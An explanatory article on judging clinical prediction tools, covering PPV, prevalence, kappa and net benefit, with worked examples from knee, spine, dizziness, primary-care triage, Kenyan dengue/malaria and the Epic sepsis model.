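| Patients the model put in this group | 176 | 40 | 18 |
| Of these, correct | 150 | 29 | 17 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 83% | 37% |
| PPV | 85% | 72% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 6% | 0.5% |

The model found nearly everyone with osteoarthritis, and 85% of the patients it put in that group had the condition (the PPV). But it also put 26 of the 81 patients without osteoarthritis in the group, a false positive rate of 32%. The PPV was high because osteoarthritis was so common in this clinic that there were few other patients to misclassify. The cholesterol models described earlier, by contrast, had low false positive rates and low PPVs.

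Most of the 26 came from the "other" group, which includes meniscal tears, tendon injuries and bursitis. The model correctly classified only 17 of the 46 patients in that group, and the counts imply that it classified at least 20 of them as having osteoarthritis. The overall accuracy of 84% hides this weakness. The paper's methods section calls this measure balanced accuracy, but 84% is ordinary accuracy (196 correct out of 234). Balanced accuracy, the average of the three sensitivities, is 73%.

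Suppose a sports clinic used the same model on 1,000 patients, of whom 10% had osteoarthritis.

| | Dutch test patients | Sports clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with osteoarthritis | 153 of 234 | 100 of 1,000 |
| True positives | 150 | 98 |
| False positives | 26 | 289 |
| PPV | 85% | 25% |

Three in four of the osteoarthritis predictions would then be wrong. The real share might be lower, because a model that relies on age would probably flag fewer of the young athletes in such a clinic, but only a test on those patients could show that.

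The model's prediction of ligament injury was more informative than its prediction of osteoarthritis, even though its PPV was lower (72% versus 85%). Being flagged raised a patient's chance of having a ligament injury from 15% to 72%, but raised the chance of osteoarthritis only from 65% to 85%. The positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, measures this change without depending directly on prevalence. It is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease, and it was about 15 for ligament injury and 3 for osteoarthritis.

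The hospital would use the predictions to book each patient with the right kind of surgeon, so most errors would lead to an appointment with the wrong one. We don't know whether the model would make fewer such errors than the present system. Oosterhoff and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy still needs to be compared with how often general practitioners refer patients to the correct subspecialty. The comparison could use the same patients, since a general practitioner had referred each of them electronically.

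### What 72% agreement means

Soin, Hirschbeck and colleagues (2022) tried a similar approach to back and neck pain in *A Pilot Study Implementing a Machine Learning Algorithm to Use Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 246 consecutive patients at an American pain clinic an iPad form with 85 items about themselves, their pain and what they could still do. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of simple splits, then predicted a diagnosis for each patient, which matched the practitioner's about 72% of the time. The most common diagnoses were lumbar radiculopathy (pain from an irritated nerve root in the lower back) and lumbar facet disease or spondylosis (wear in the lower spine, including the small facet joints that link the vertebrae).

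How good 72% is depends on what share of patients had the most common diagnosis, as it does for knee pain. It also depends on whether the tree was tested on new patients, because a tree with 85 inputs can easily overfit a sample of 246.

Even with better testing of this kind, the software's accuracy can't be worked out from how often it agrees with practitioners. Suppose the practitioners diagnose 70 of every 100 patients correctly and the software agrees with them on 72. The software's accuracy could then be anywhere from 42% to 98%. It is 98% if the software agrees with all 70 correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, and is right about the other 28 patients, whom the practitioners misdiagnosed. It is 42% if the software agrees with all 30 wrong diagnoses and only 42 of the correct ones.

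Software that was right about every patient would agree with these practitioners only 70% of the time, a slightly lower score than that of the software in the example. Software that copied the practitioners' diagnoses perfectly would score 100% while being wrong about 30 patients in every 100.

A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses can also learn their systematic mistakes. If a clinic attributes any back pain that worsens on leaning backwards to the facet joints, a model trained on its records will do the same, and its agreement score will rise. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because the model may average them out and become more accurate than the clinicians. But testing it against those clinicians' diagnoses could not show this, because every improvement would count as an error.

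Agreement can also rise because the tool is given the same kind of evidence the clinician used. When Siebelt and colleagues gave their hip model an X-ray score for osteoarthritis as well as the questionnaire, its accuracy rose from 69% to 83%. Surgeons commonly use X-rays to diagnose osteoarthritis, so some of that gain may come from better predicting what the surgeon would write.

### How accurate doctors are about facet joints, ligaments and menisci

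Researchers have tested doctors' diagnoses of some of the same conditions against independent standards. For facet joint pain, the usual standard is a diagnostic block, in which a doctor injects local anaesthetic around the nerves that serve the joint. If the pain fades, the joint was probably causing it. Maas, Juch and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of patient history and physical examination*, found 12 studies that compared history or examination findings with blocks. Sensitivity ranged from 11% to 100% and specificity from 66% to 91%. Most findings were tested in only one study, with a high risk of bias. The reviewers concluded that history and examination cannot reduce the need for a block.

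Kemp's test is one of the best-known examinations for facet joint pain. The patient leans back and twists to compress the facet joints. According to the review *Chronic Low Back Pain*, the only measure of accuracy above 50% in pooled data on the test was the negative predictive value, at 57% to 60%. About four in ten patients with a negative test therefore had facet pain anyway.

Doctors diagnose knee complaints more accurately, at least when they are specialists. Décary, Fallaha and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical diagnosis of partial or complete anterior cruciate ligament tears*, studied 279 people with knee complaints in Quebec. A physiotherapist took each patient's history and examined the knee. An experienced physician then did the same independently, looked at the scans, and made the final diagnosis. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was required if the physician suspected a torn ligament.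 The final diagnosis was a torn anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) in 43 patients (15%).

A history of injury while pivoting on the knee, combined with a popping sensation at the time, had a positive likelihood ratio of 9.8, which implies a PPV of about 64% in these patients. The Lachman test, in which the examiner pulls the shin forward to see whether it slides, had a ratio of 38, for a PPV of about 87%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the physician's own history and examination helped to determine the final diagnosis.

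Décary and colleagues note that ACL tears account for 15% of knee disorders in secondary care but only 4% in primary care. At 4%, the PPV of the two history items falls to 29% and that of the Lachman test to about 62%. The Dutch model's PPV would also fall if general practitioners used it, as Oosterhoff and colleagues suggest. If ligament injuries made up 4% of the practitioners' knee patients, the PPV of the model's ligament prediction would fall from 72% to about 38%.

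Other studies used arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the joint with a camera. *The Validation of Clinical Examination and MRI as a Diagnostic Tool* covers 60 patients with suspected ligament or meniscal injuries. Clinical examination for ACL tears had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 75% and a PPV of 96%. These percentages are consistent only if 52 of the 60 patients had a tear, which would make the accuracy 88%, although the paper reports 83%. Diagnosing a tear in every patient would have been 87% accurate. The specificity is based on the eight patients without a tear, two of whom the examiners misdiagnosed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV among primary care patients would be about 13%.

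The meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, is harder to assess. *Diagnostic Accuracy of McMurray's Test for Meniscal Injury of the Knee Joint* cites a study by Palmanovich and colleagues of 753 patients whose surgeons recorded a diagnosis before arthroscopy. Arthroscopy confirmed 65% of suspected inner meniscus tears and 54% of suspected outer meniscus tears. An Afghan study, *Critically low accuracy of MRI in knee injury diagnosis*, reports a PPV of 92% for physical examination. However, MRI was wrong more often than right in that study, so its results may reflect local conditions more than meniscal diagnosis in general.

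| Clinical diagnosis | Patients | Answer key | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL tear, from two history items | 279 with knee complaints | Expert diagnosis with MRI | 64% |
| ACL tear, from examination | 60 with suspected injuries | Arthroscopy | 96% |
| Inner meniscal tear | Arthroscopy patients | Arthroscopy | 65% |
| Outer meniscal tear | Arthroscopy patients | Arthroscopy | 54% |
| Meniscal tear, Afghan study | Arthroscopy patients | Arthroscopy | 92% |

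The spinal software's 72% can't be compared with the 11% at the bottom of the range for facet pain, so the two figures don't show that the software outperforms doctors. The 72% measures agreement with a practitioner, while the 11% is the share of patients with a positive nerve block whom a clinical finding identified. If the practitioners at the pain clinic had been scored the way the software was, they would have got 100%, because their own diagnoses were counted as correct. The software might have done better or worse than they did if it had been scored against nerve blocks.

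The knee figures can't be compared either. The Dutch model detected 83% of ligament injuries of any kind, in a group where 15% of patients had one, and was scored against the surgeon's recorded diagnosis. The examiners in the arthroscopy study detected 90% of ACL tears specifically, in a group where 87% of patients had one.

It also matters which doctors the developer compares the tool with. Décary and colleagues cite evidence that an expert's examination for an ACL tear can be as good as MRI, but that only 10% to 15% of patients with a tear get the correct diagnosis when they first seek help. For a tool meant for general practitioners, the 10% to 15% figure is the right benchmark, rather than the accuracy of experts.

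### False positives before a scan, an operation or an injection

A false suspicion of a torn meniscus does little physical harm if the next step is an MRI scan, although scans cost money and patients may have to wait for them. If the next step is arthroscopy, the patient has an operation for a tear that isn't there. At the confirmation rates Palmanovich and colleagues reported, surgeons who relied on their clinical diagnosis would operate about three times for every two tears they found in the inner meniscus, and almost twice for every tear in the outer one. Palmanovich and colleagues therefore recommended extra imaging when surgeons suspect an isolated meniscal injury.

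The test used to confirm facet pain is itself an injection near the spine, and it is often wrong. *Psoas Compartment Block Versus Medial Branch Block for Low Back Pain* cites a 1999 series of 120 patients in which 45% had facet pain and the false positive rate was 41%. At those rates, even if the block detected every case of facet pain, a third of the patients with a positive result would not have it. Doctors therefore often repeat the block on another day. According to the review *Spinal Injections*, they use a short-acting anaesthetic the first time and a long-acting one the second, and ask the patient to keep a pain diary.

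How much the second block helps depends on which patients are given the first. The figures below assume that the block detects every case and that errors in the first block are unrelated to errors in the second.

| Prevalence of facet pain before any block | PPV after one positive block | PPV after two |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 67% | 83% |
| 15% | 30% | 51% |

The second column of percentages is optimistic, because a patient who feels better after any injection is likely to do so twice.

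A triage tool that sent too many patients for blocks would lower the prevalence of facet joint pain among those who had the injections. It would therefore cause more unnecessary injections and make each positive result less trustworthy. A false positive could then lead to the usual treatment, radiofrequency denervation, which uses heat to destroy the nerves to the joint. Schütz, Cakir and colleagues (2011), in *Diagnostic Value of Lumbar Facet Joint Injection*, say that the diagnosis often leads to major spinal surgery, and doubt that a single block can identify a painful joint. A low PPV is much easier to accept when the confirmatory test is accurate enough to catch the tool's mistakes.

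### Dizziness and diagnoses that are close

Dizziness has many causes with similar symptoms, and some common ones have no definitive test. On The Level's *A New Tool to Help Diagnose Vestibular Disorders* (2025) describes a model for six causes of dizziness, including Menière's disease and vestibular migraine. The American Academy of Audiology reports that the developers used data from 3,349 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, and that patients must answer 145 questions about their history. The developers selected 50 features from the data using computer analysis and experts' advice.

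They tuned the model for high sensitivity to disorders with less invasive treatments, such as positional vertigo (brief spells of spinning when the head moves). They tuned it for high specificity for Menière's disease, where the wrong treatment can do harm.

The overall accuracy of 88.4% includes the 60.9% of cases in which the model was exactly right and the 27.5% in which it chose a similar disorder. It was wrong in the remaining 11.6%. Choosing a similar disorder may be enough to send the patient to the right specialist, but On The Level notes that disorders with similar symptoms can need different treatments. For a tool that guides treatment, 60.9% is the safer figure to quote. Anyone comparing the 88.4% with doctors' accuracy would need to give doctors credit for choosing similar disorders too.

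Amir Kheradmand, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University and board president of the patient organisation that publishes the magazine, raised the more basic objection that the developers had trained and tested the model on vestibular specialists' opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses. In his view, the result shows "how closely the system can mirror an expert's clinical judgment".

That could still be useful, because most people with dizziness don't see a vestibular specialist first, and a tool that reliably predicted a specialist's diagnosis could help a family doctor. The specialists' diagnoses would also be a reasonable standard for comparing the tool with family doctors, provided that both assessed the same patients, but they could not show that the tool was better than the specialists. Many patients also never get a diagnosis. *Current insights on predicting vestibular diseases using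 machine learning* cites a study in which 45% of patients with dizziness didn't get one, but a model that has to choose one of six disorders will give every patient a label.

*Artificial intelligence-driven clinical auxiliary diagnosis of benign paroxysmal positional vertigo*, a review of tools for positional vertigo, makes a comparison that these differences rule out. It compares a model's 85% accuracy in a study of 7,660 patients with a misdiagnosis rate of about 70% for inner-ear balance disorders in emergency departments, and calls the difference a significant improvement. The model had to separate patients with positional vertigo from an equal number of controls, so guessing would have been right half the time. Emergency doctors have to choose from a much longer list of possible causes of dizziness, including stroke. If the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 85%, its PPV would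 be 39% in a clinic where one patient in ten had positional vertigo.

### When the doctors don't agree with one another

Clinicians' opinions work best as an answer key when different clinicians agree. Entezarjou, Edstedt Bonamy and colleagues (2020), in *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care*, checked whether they do. Swedish patients had described common complaints, such as coughs, rashes and headaches, in an automated online interview. One experienced primary care doctor read 300 of the resulting reports and decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers reduced these decisions to whether or not the patient needed an urgent physical examination, and trained a model on them. Five other doctors then triaged a second set of reports, and their majority vote became the answer key for 276 of those reports.

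The model matched the panel's majority judgment on 64% of the reports, while labelling every case non-urgent would have matched it on 67%. The model missed 52 of the 90 cases that the panel considered urgent.

Since two people who guess will often agree by luck, Entezarjou and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

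A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The panel called 33% of the cases urgent and the model 31%. Two raters who labeled cases urgent at random at those rates would agree on 56.6% of cases. The model and the panel agreed on 63.8%, so the model's kappa was (0.638 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566), or 0.17.

The doctors agreed with one another only slightly more, with an average kappa of 0.20. Comparing this with the model's 0.17 is slightly unfair to the doctors, because the model was compared with a majority vote, which smooths out individual quirks, while the doctors were compared with other individuals. The model's kappa with individual doctors averaged 0.11 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.24.

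The experienced doctor whose decisions had trained the model later triaged 50 of the reports again and reached the same decision on 78% of them (a kappa of 0.55). The doctor gave opposite answers on the other 11, so if each report has a right answer, at least 11 of the 100 decisions must have been wrong. A model that reproduced the doctor's first decisions exactly would have matched only 78% of the second set.

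Entezarjou and colleagues conclude that such disagreement limits how far developers can rely on doctors' decisions to automate triage in primary care. More training data would not remove this limit. Doctors probably perform better in practice than in the study, since they can normally question the patient in a chat before deciding, and the panel could not. The complaints were also mild, which makes it harder to separate urgent cases from non-urgent ones. Earlier studies generally found good agreement among triage nurses in emergency departments, so clinicians' judgments may be a more reliable benchmark there.

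### Scoring a tool by what happened to the patients

Ellertsson, Hlynsson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Triaging Patients With Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Symptoms in Primary Care* that physicians' diagnoses are a poor benchmark because they contain human biases and errors, so they evaluated their model by what happened to patients afterwards. They trained it on 1,500 clinical notes from Reykjavík, using only details that a patient could supply before an appointment. The model still learned to predict the doctor's diagnosis, which was either a common cold or one of the other respiratory conditions in the study, such as bronchitis, asthma or pneumonia. For the evaluation, they divided new patients into ten risk groups by the model's score and looked at outcomes including X-ray results, return visits within a week and antibiotic prescriptions.

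In one of the two test sets, the model's results depended greatly on whether it was scored against doctors' diagnoses or X-ray results. This set contained 664 patients whose doctors had diagnosed influenza, and the rule used in training placed all of them in the more serious category. The model put 301 of them in the five low-risk groups, so judged by the doctors' diagnoses, it misclassified about 45% of the patients. Judged by the X-ray results, it missed nobody, because only two patients had signs of pneumonia on an X-ray and both were in the high-risk groups.

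In the other test set, of 500 patients, all three X-rays with signs of pneumonia also came from the high-risk groups. Ellertsson and colleagues suggest that the model could eliminate X-ray referrals for low-risk patients, which would avoid up to a third of X-rays without missing a positive one. The evidence for this is weak. The model detected all five cases, but that is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 57%, and the difference between the high-risk and low-risk groups was not statistically significant in either set. Doctors had also sent only 14 of the 466 low-risk patients for an X-ray, so it is unknown what X-rays of the other 452 would have shown.

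Doctors' judgment therefore affects the outcomes used to score the model even here, because a patient whose doctor orders no X-ray cannot have a positive one. Antibiotic prescriptions, the only outcome that differed significantly between the risk groups in both test sets, depend even more directly on the doctor. Forty percent of the low-risk patients in the first test set got antibiotics, although the benefit is debatable for all of their diagnoses. If prescriptions were treated as the correct answer, a model would be scored as correct for predicting unnecessary treatment.

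Return visits depend less on the first doctor's opinion, since patients often decide for themselves to come back. In the first test set, 5.4% of low-risk patients and 10.7% of high-risk patients had another primary care assessment within a week, a difference that could be due to chance. In the influenza set, the rates were 9.9% and 9.6%. To find out how many cases of pneumonia the model misses, the researchers would need to X-ray a random sample of low-risk patients, whether or not their doctors thought it necessary.

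## Dengue and malaria in Kenyan children: clinicians and algorithms on the same patients

Unlike in the Reykjavík study, researchers studying feverish children in Kenya could count the missed cases, because they tested for dengue whether or not anyone suspected it. Vu, Krystosik and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of acute dengue virus infection, with and without concurrent malaria infection*, compared clinicians with six algorithms at diagnosing dengue and malaria, two mosquito-borne infections. The clinicians were 80% accurate for dengue, though they did no better than chance, and 82% accurate for malaria, for which they had test results. The similarity of these figures to each other and to the 80% from the outpatient clinics is therefore misleading.

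The researchers enrolled children aged 1 to 17 who came to one of four public clinics with a fever between 2014 and 2019. Clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients in Kenya but are not physicians, examined and diagnosed the children. The clinics tested for malaria during the visit. The dengue tests were done later, and checked for the virus's genetic material in the first blood sample and for antibodies that had appeared by a second visit four weeks afterwards. Results for both diseases were available for 6,208 visits. Children had dengue at 485 of these visits (7.8%), malaria at 3,145 (50.7%), and both at 265.

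Vu and colleagues turned the recorded symptoms and examination findings into 113 yes-or-no features, such as cough, rash and tender joints. They trained the algorithms on 70% of the children and compared them with the clinical officers on the other 1,861.

### Dengue: 80% accurate and no better than a lottery

| | Dengue | No dengue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer diagnosed dengue | 21 | 254 | 275 |
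| Officer did not diagnose dengue | 124 | 1,462 | 1,586 |
| Total | 145 | 1,716 | 1,861 |

The officers' PPV was 7.6% (21 out of 275), close to the prevalence of 7.8%. A random selection of 275 children would be expected to include about 21 cases. The officers, who had received training on the signs of dengue before the study, diagnosed it in 14.5% of the children who had it and 14.8% of those who did not. The confidence interval for the PPV runs from 5% to 11%, so they may have had some ability to recognise dengue, but not much.

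The 80% accuracy is also about what chance would produce. The officers answered "no dengue" for 85% of the children, and 92% of the children did not have it. If the officers had given the same proportion of "no dengue" answers at random, they would have been right about 80% of the time.

Five of the six algorithms diagnosed no child with dengue and were 92.2% accurate because 92.2% of the children did not have it. The sixth, boosted logistic regression (which combines many simple rules into one score), found 8 of the 145 cases and wrongly flagged 29 other children. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.1%, but its PPV was 22%, nearly three times the prevalence. Flagging the same number of children at random would do that well only about once in a hundred tries. Although it missed most cases, boosted logistic regression showed some sign of recognising dengue, while the clinicians and the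 other five algorithms showed none.

Vu and colleagues were mainly interested in disease surveillance, which depends on what clinicians suspect in places without dengue tests. A health ministry that counted the officers' diagnoses in this group would have recorded 275 dengue cases when there were 145, and more than nine in ten of the recorded cases would not have been dengue.

### Malaria: the clinicians had the test result

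For malaria, the officers look far better than the algorithms. They correctly diagnosed malaria in 803 of the 943 children who had it and wrongly diagnosed it in 188 of the 918 who did not, for a PPV of 81%. The most accurate algorithm, a support vector machine, classified 69% of the children correctly. Naive Bayes found 94% of the malaria cases, but only by diagnosing malaria in 91% of all the children.

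The algorithms had only symptoms and examination findings to work with, while the officers also had whatever malaria testing their clinic could do at the visit. Vu and colleagues counted a child as having malaria if a blood smear showed parasites or, where there was no smear result, if a rapid test was positive. The clinics used the same kinds of test in routine care. The officers' 82% therefore largely measures how often their diagnosis matched a result they could look up, and it is weak evidence of how well anyone can recognise malaria from history and examination. It is surprising that the figure isn't higher. The paper doesn't explain the 328 mismatches, but some officers may have made a diagnosis before the result came back, or diagnosed malaria despite a negative test.

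The comparison was unfair, even though the patients and the answer key were the same, because the clinicians and the algorithms had different information. Vu and colleagues point out this difference in their discussion, and their abstract mentions that the clinics could test for malaria. But the sentence in the abstract that gives the 82% doesn't repeat this, so a developer who copies the number into a table of physician benchmarks will lose that context.

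Algorithms given the test result would have learned to repeat it and scored close to 100%, so a fair comparison needs the officers' opinion from before the result. Hampton and colleagues collected opinions of this kind by having doctors write down a diagnosis after each step. We don't know what the Kenyan officers would have scored. An earlier study of children in a malaria-endemic area, *Predictive Value of Fever and Palmar Pallor for P. falciparum Parasitaemia*, concluded that a decision rule based on clinical signs would miss a significant proportion of malaria cases and could not replace testing.

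The officers also knew the malaria result when they considered dengue, which may have led them to miss dengue cases. A positive malaria test seems to explain the fever, so a clinician may not look for a second infection. In this population, dengue was about as common among the children with malaria (8.4%) as among those without it (7.2%), so a positive malaria test was not a reason to rule out dengue. Of the 1,861 children in the comparison, 79 had both infections, and neither the officers nor any algorithm identified both in any of them.

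### Why tuning for accuracy produced algorithms that found nothing

Vu and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise accuracy. Accuracy counts correctly clearing a child without dengue the same as correctly flagging a child with it, so flagging a child raises expected accuracy only if the child is more likely than not to have dengue. At a prevalence of 7.8%, there are almost 12 children without dengue for each one with it, so a child's probability of dengue exceeds 50% only if the child's symptoms are at least about 12 times as common in dengue as in other fevers.

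Hardly any finding in the study was that informative. Bloodshot eyes were about three times as common in children with dengue as in the others, and tender joints a little over twice as common. Visible weakness was about 12 times as common, but the officers noted it in only 24 of the 6,208 children, and half of those 24 had dengue. The task was harder still because the algorithms had to sort children into four groups (dengue, malaria, both or neither), which split the dengue cases into two even rarer groups.

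An algorithm can distinguish higher-risk children from lower-risk ones and still flag nobody, if all its risk estimates fall below the cut-off. It might give one child a 30% chance of dengue and another a 2% chance, and classify both as negative. The published results cover only one cut-off per algorithm, so we can't tell from them whether the five that found no cases could rank children by risk. The data are public, so anyone could check by lowering the cut-off.

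How far to lower it depends on the harm done by each kind of error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that acting on a 10% probability means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. They recommend a measure called net benefit, which subtracts the false positives from the true positives after weighting them by this ratio:

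Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients

where *t* is the threshold probability. The table below applies the formula to the Kenyan children but leaves out the final division, so that the results are in cases. The thresholds are illustrative, and one can think of "flagging" a child as sending the child for a dengue test.

| | Cases found | False positives | Accuracy | Net cases, *t* = 10% | Net cases, *t* = 5% |
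|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted logistic regression | 8 | 29 | 91% | 5 | 6 |
| Clinical officers | 21 | 254 | 80% | −7 | 8 |
| Flag everybody | 145 | 1,716 | 8% | −46 | 55 |

If a case found is worth nine unnecessary tests, the algorithm is slightly better than flagging nobody and the officers are worse. If it is worth 19, testing every child is the best policy by a wide margin, and the policies rank in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. The officers' positive score in the last column does not show skill, since testing 275 children at random would have scored about the same.

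### Can anyone detect dengue from symptoms at this prevalence?

Vu and colleagues conclude that neither humans nor machines can detect dengue from clinical findings alone at 8% prevalence. The evidence is strong for these clinical officers, but for machines it shows only that six algorithms failed when tuned for the wrong goal.

The study's data contain some signal about which children had dengue. Across all 6,208 children, a rule that flagged everyone with tender joints would have found 22% of the dengue cases with a PPV of 17%. That is better than the officers on both measures, although choosing a rule after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Flagging every child at the rural clinic in Chulaimbo, regardless of symptoms, would have done better still. Dengue was present in 150 of the 770 children there, so this rule would have found 31% of all the cases with a PPV of 19%,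 but nobody could have known to use it without first testing children at Chulaimbo. If the officers there recorded tender joints more often than officers elsewhere, the symptom may seem predictive partly because dengue was more common at that clinic.

Symptoms also predicted dengue only weakly in studies outside Kenya. Williams, Brintz and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of population-level data sources into an individual-level clinical prediction model*, used records of 12,833 patients at a Thai hospital, 45% of whom had dengue. A model using only age, cough and nausea had an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Adding climate data, estimates of local immunity and recent nearby cases raised the AUC to 0.70. Hauner, Aroni-Sierra and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the diagnostic performance of clinical, serological and molecular approaches*, reported an AUC of 0.65 in Peru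 for a model based on rash, abdominal pain and painful hand joints.

But the link between these symptoms and dengue varies by country. In Thailand, cough was less common in patients with dengue than in those without it (29% against 43%), while in Kenya it was slightly more common (45% against 41%). Nausea was associated with dengue in Thailand but not in Kenya. In Peru, where the researchers had excluded patients with malaria, patients with abdominal pain had more than twice the odds of dengue. In Kenya, where half the children had malaria, those with abdominal pain were less likely to have dengue. Whether a symptom suggests dengue depends on which other illnesses could have caused it, so a developer could not adapt the Thai model to Kenya just by lowering its threshold.

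A broad clinical definition can catch most dengue cases, but it also flags most children who don't have dengue. *Diagnostic accuracy of the WHO clinical definitions for dengue* (Raafat, Loganathan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of the World Health Organization's 2009 definition, which requires a fever plus any two items from a list including vomiting, rash, and aches and pains. The definition had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 31%. At the Kenyan prevalence, it would flag about 71% of children, with a PPV of 10%. A clinic that tested only those children would need about 10 tests to find each case, compared with 13 if it tested everybody. Clinical findings therefore have some ability to detect dengue, but they save very little testing.

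### Adding a blood count or a rapid test

Later models do better with a simple blood count, because dengue often lowers white cell and platelet counts. During a 2022 outbreak in Nicaragua, no symptom was significantly associated with dengue after statistical adjustment, but both counts were, according to *Acute Febrile Illness Associated with an Emerging Dengue 4 GIIb Variant*. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) tested a model that uses only age and the two counts. On data from the Philippines, where 16% of patients had dengue, they set the threshold at 21% instead of 50%. Sensitivity and specificity were both 78%, and the PPV was 41%.

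The table shows the PPV each method would have at the Kenyan prevalence if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They probably wouldn't, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 7.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinical officers | 14% | 85% | 8% |
| Boosted logistic regression, Kenya | 6% | 98% | 22% |
| WHO 2009 definition | 93% | 31% | 10% |
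| Symptoms, climate and local data, Thailand | 55% | 70% | 14% |
| Age and blood counts, Philippines | 78% | 78% | 23% |
| Rapid NS1 test, Peru | 72% | 96% | 63% |

The Philippine model has about the same PPV as the Kenyan algorithm but detects 14 times the proportion of cases. However, the thresholds from earlier models would not have worked in the Philippines. Lu and colleagues trained the model on each of five datasets and tested it on the others, and found that a threshold set in one population often gave high sensitivity and low specificity in another, or the reverse. Correcting the predicted probabilities for local prevalence improved them in 20 of 28 pairings. The correction can be large. If a model trained where 45% of patients have dengue gives a child a 50% chance of having it, the corrected figure at the Kenyan prevalence is about 9%. The correction also assumes that dengue presents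 the same way in both places, which was not true of cough and nausea.

Blood counts are not always so informative. In *Tree-Based Machine Learning for Diagnostic Classification of Dengue Fever*, Yilmaz, Kucukakcali and Akbulut (2026) used 18 measurements, mostly from blood counts, to classify patients at a hospital in Bangladesh, 68% of whom had dengue. Their best model had an AUC of only 0.71. At a threshold of 56%, it found 191 of 209 cases but also flagged 52 of the 96 patients without dengue. The PPV was 79%, but it would be about 12% at the Kenyan prevalence.

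Yilmaz and colleagues also tried oversampling, a common remedy for algorithms that perform poorly on the rarer group. It adds synthetic patients from that group, here patients without dengue, to the training data. In one of their models, a random forest, specificity rose from 34% to 44% and sensitivity fell by about three points, while the AUC hardly changed. Changing the threshold would have had roughly the same effect. Oversampling might have made the Kenyan algorithms flag more children, but it could not have added diagnostic information that the symptoms lacked.

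The biggest improvement comes from testing for the virus itself. Adding a rapid test for NS1, a protein that the dengue virus releases into the blood, raised the AUC of the Peruvian symptom model from 0.65 to 0.89. This supports the recommendation of Vu and colleagues to give clinics dengue tests, even though their algorithms were a poor measure of how well symptoms can identify dengue. Blood-count models may not be a practical substitute, since most Kenyan public clinics have poor and inconsistent access to blood counts too.

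Without a confirmatory test, a false positive stays in the child's record as a diagnosis. Hauner and colleagues warn that a mistaken diagnosis of dengue can delay antibiotics for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that also begins with a fever and can kill. The 254 Kenyan children wrongly diagnosed with dengue were exposed to this risk. Missing dengue is also dangerous, because patients with warning signs need monitoring for shock and bleeding, and the officers missed it in 124 children.

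## Hospital sepsis alerts: what a low positive predictive value costs on the ward

Doctors have no rapid test that can settle whether a patient has sepsis, as one could have for dengue in the Kenyan children. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When software warns that a patient may be developing it, someone has to go to the bedside, look for a source of infection, and usually order blood cultures and a lactate level (a rough sign of how badly the circulation is failing). Cultures can take days, and a negative one doesn't rule sepsis out, so doctors often have to decide about antibiotics before they know whether the patient has it.

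The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, updated in 2026, recommend antibiotics within about an hour if sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, followed by antibiotics within three hours if doctors still suspect an infection. Most sepsis alert systems give too many false alarms for an alert alone to make sepsis "probable".

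### The original Epic model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly evaluated it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6 before the patient met their definition of sepsis.

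The model alerted on 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, its PPV 12% and its false positive rate 17%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, a figure known as the number needed to evaluate (1 / PPV). That assumes they respond only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed the patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

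Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so its model was trained to predict what clinicians already suspected.

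Wong, Otles and colleagues also checked which septic patients had received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The approximate counts below follow from their figures and one reported by Healthcare Innovation.

| Septic patients | Model alerted | Model did not alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely antibiotics | 660 | 1,025 | 1,685 |
| No timely antibiotics | 183 | 684 | 867 |
| Total | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |

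Clinicians treated about 66% of the septic patients in time, while the model flagged 33%. Both figures cover the same patients, but the comparison favours the clinicians, who had until three hours after onset, whereas the model had to alert before onset. The comparison also gives no PPV for the clinicians, because the table leaves out patients without sepsis who received antibiotics.

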